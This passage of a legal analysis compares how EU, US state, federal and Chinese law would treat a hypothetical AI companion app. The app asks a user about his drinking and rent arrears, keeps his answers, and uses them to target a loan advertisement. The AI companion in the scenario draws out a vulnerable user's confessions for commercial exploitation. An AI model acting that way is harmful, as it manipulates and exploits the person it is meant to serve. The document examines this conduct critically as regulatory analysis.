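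In the EU, the company might justify asking about his evenings and remembering the answer as part of providing companionship. Advertising is a different purpose and needs its own legal basis. His drinking probably counts as health data, so the company would need his explicit consent, not just a line in the general terms, to use it for advertising. His rent arrears aren't special category data, but data minimisation still applies to them. In *Schrems v Meta* (2024), the EU's Court of Justice held that a company can't use all the personal data it holds to target advertising without limits on time or type of data. The same limits would apply to a companion app that kept every confession indefinitely for advertising.

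The AI Act's ban on exploiting people's economic situation might apply to the loan advertisement. A regulator would have to show that the system materially distorted his behaviour and was reasonably likely to cause him significant harm. The question about money would be harder to challenge on its own, especially if the companion had responded with useful advice about his rent. The Act's preamble states that ordinary, lawful advertising isn't in itself harmful manipulation.

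In New York, the company must remind him that the companion isn't human and have a plan for signs of suicide. California's law adds little for an adult who already knows the companion isn't human. Both states' companion laws would allow the questions, the stored answers and the loan advertisement. Utah's law would forbid using his messages to choose the advertisement if the app presented itself as help with a mental health condition, but perhaps not if it offered only friendship.

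Federal law matters if a company misleads its users. In 2023 the Federal Trade Commission required the online counselling service BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million after finding that it had shared users' health data for advertising despite promising to keep it private. An AI companion company that broke the same promise would run the same risk. One that plainly told users it shared their data for advertising would be safer from a charge of misleading them, even if few of them read the notice.

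In China, the authorities could treat the questions themselves as a violation of Article 8, particularly if the company had designed them to collect information for its advertising. Article 16 would prohibit the company from sending his conversations to the lender without his consent, but not from using them to choose advertisements within its own app. That use is covered by China's general personal information law, which requires separate consent for sensitive information such as health data.

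If the company dropped the advertising and kept the answers only for the companion's memory, but asked the same questions, most of the objections under EU law would disappear, provided the company had a legal basis and good security. Utah's advertising rule would no longer matter, and New York and California would require the same notices as before. Only China's Article 8 would still directly address whether the companion should have asked the user about his drinking and his rent.
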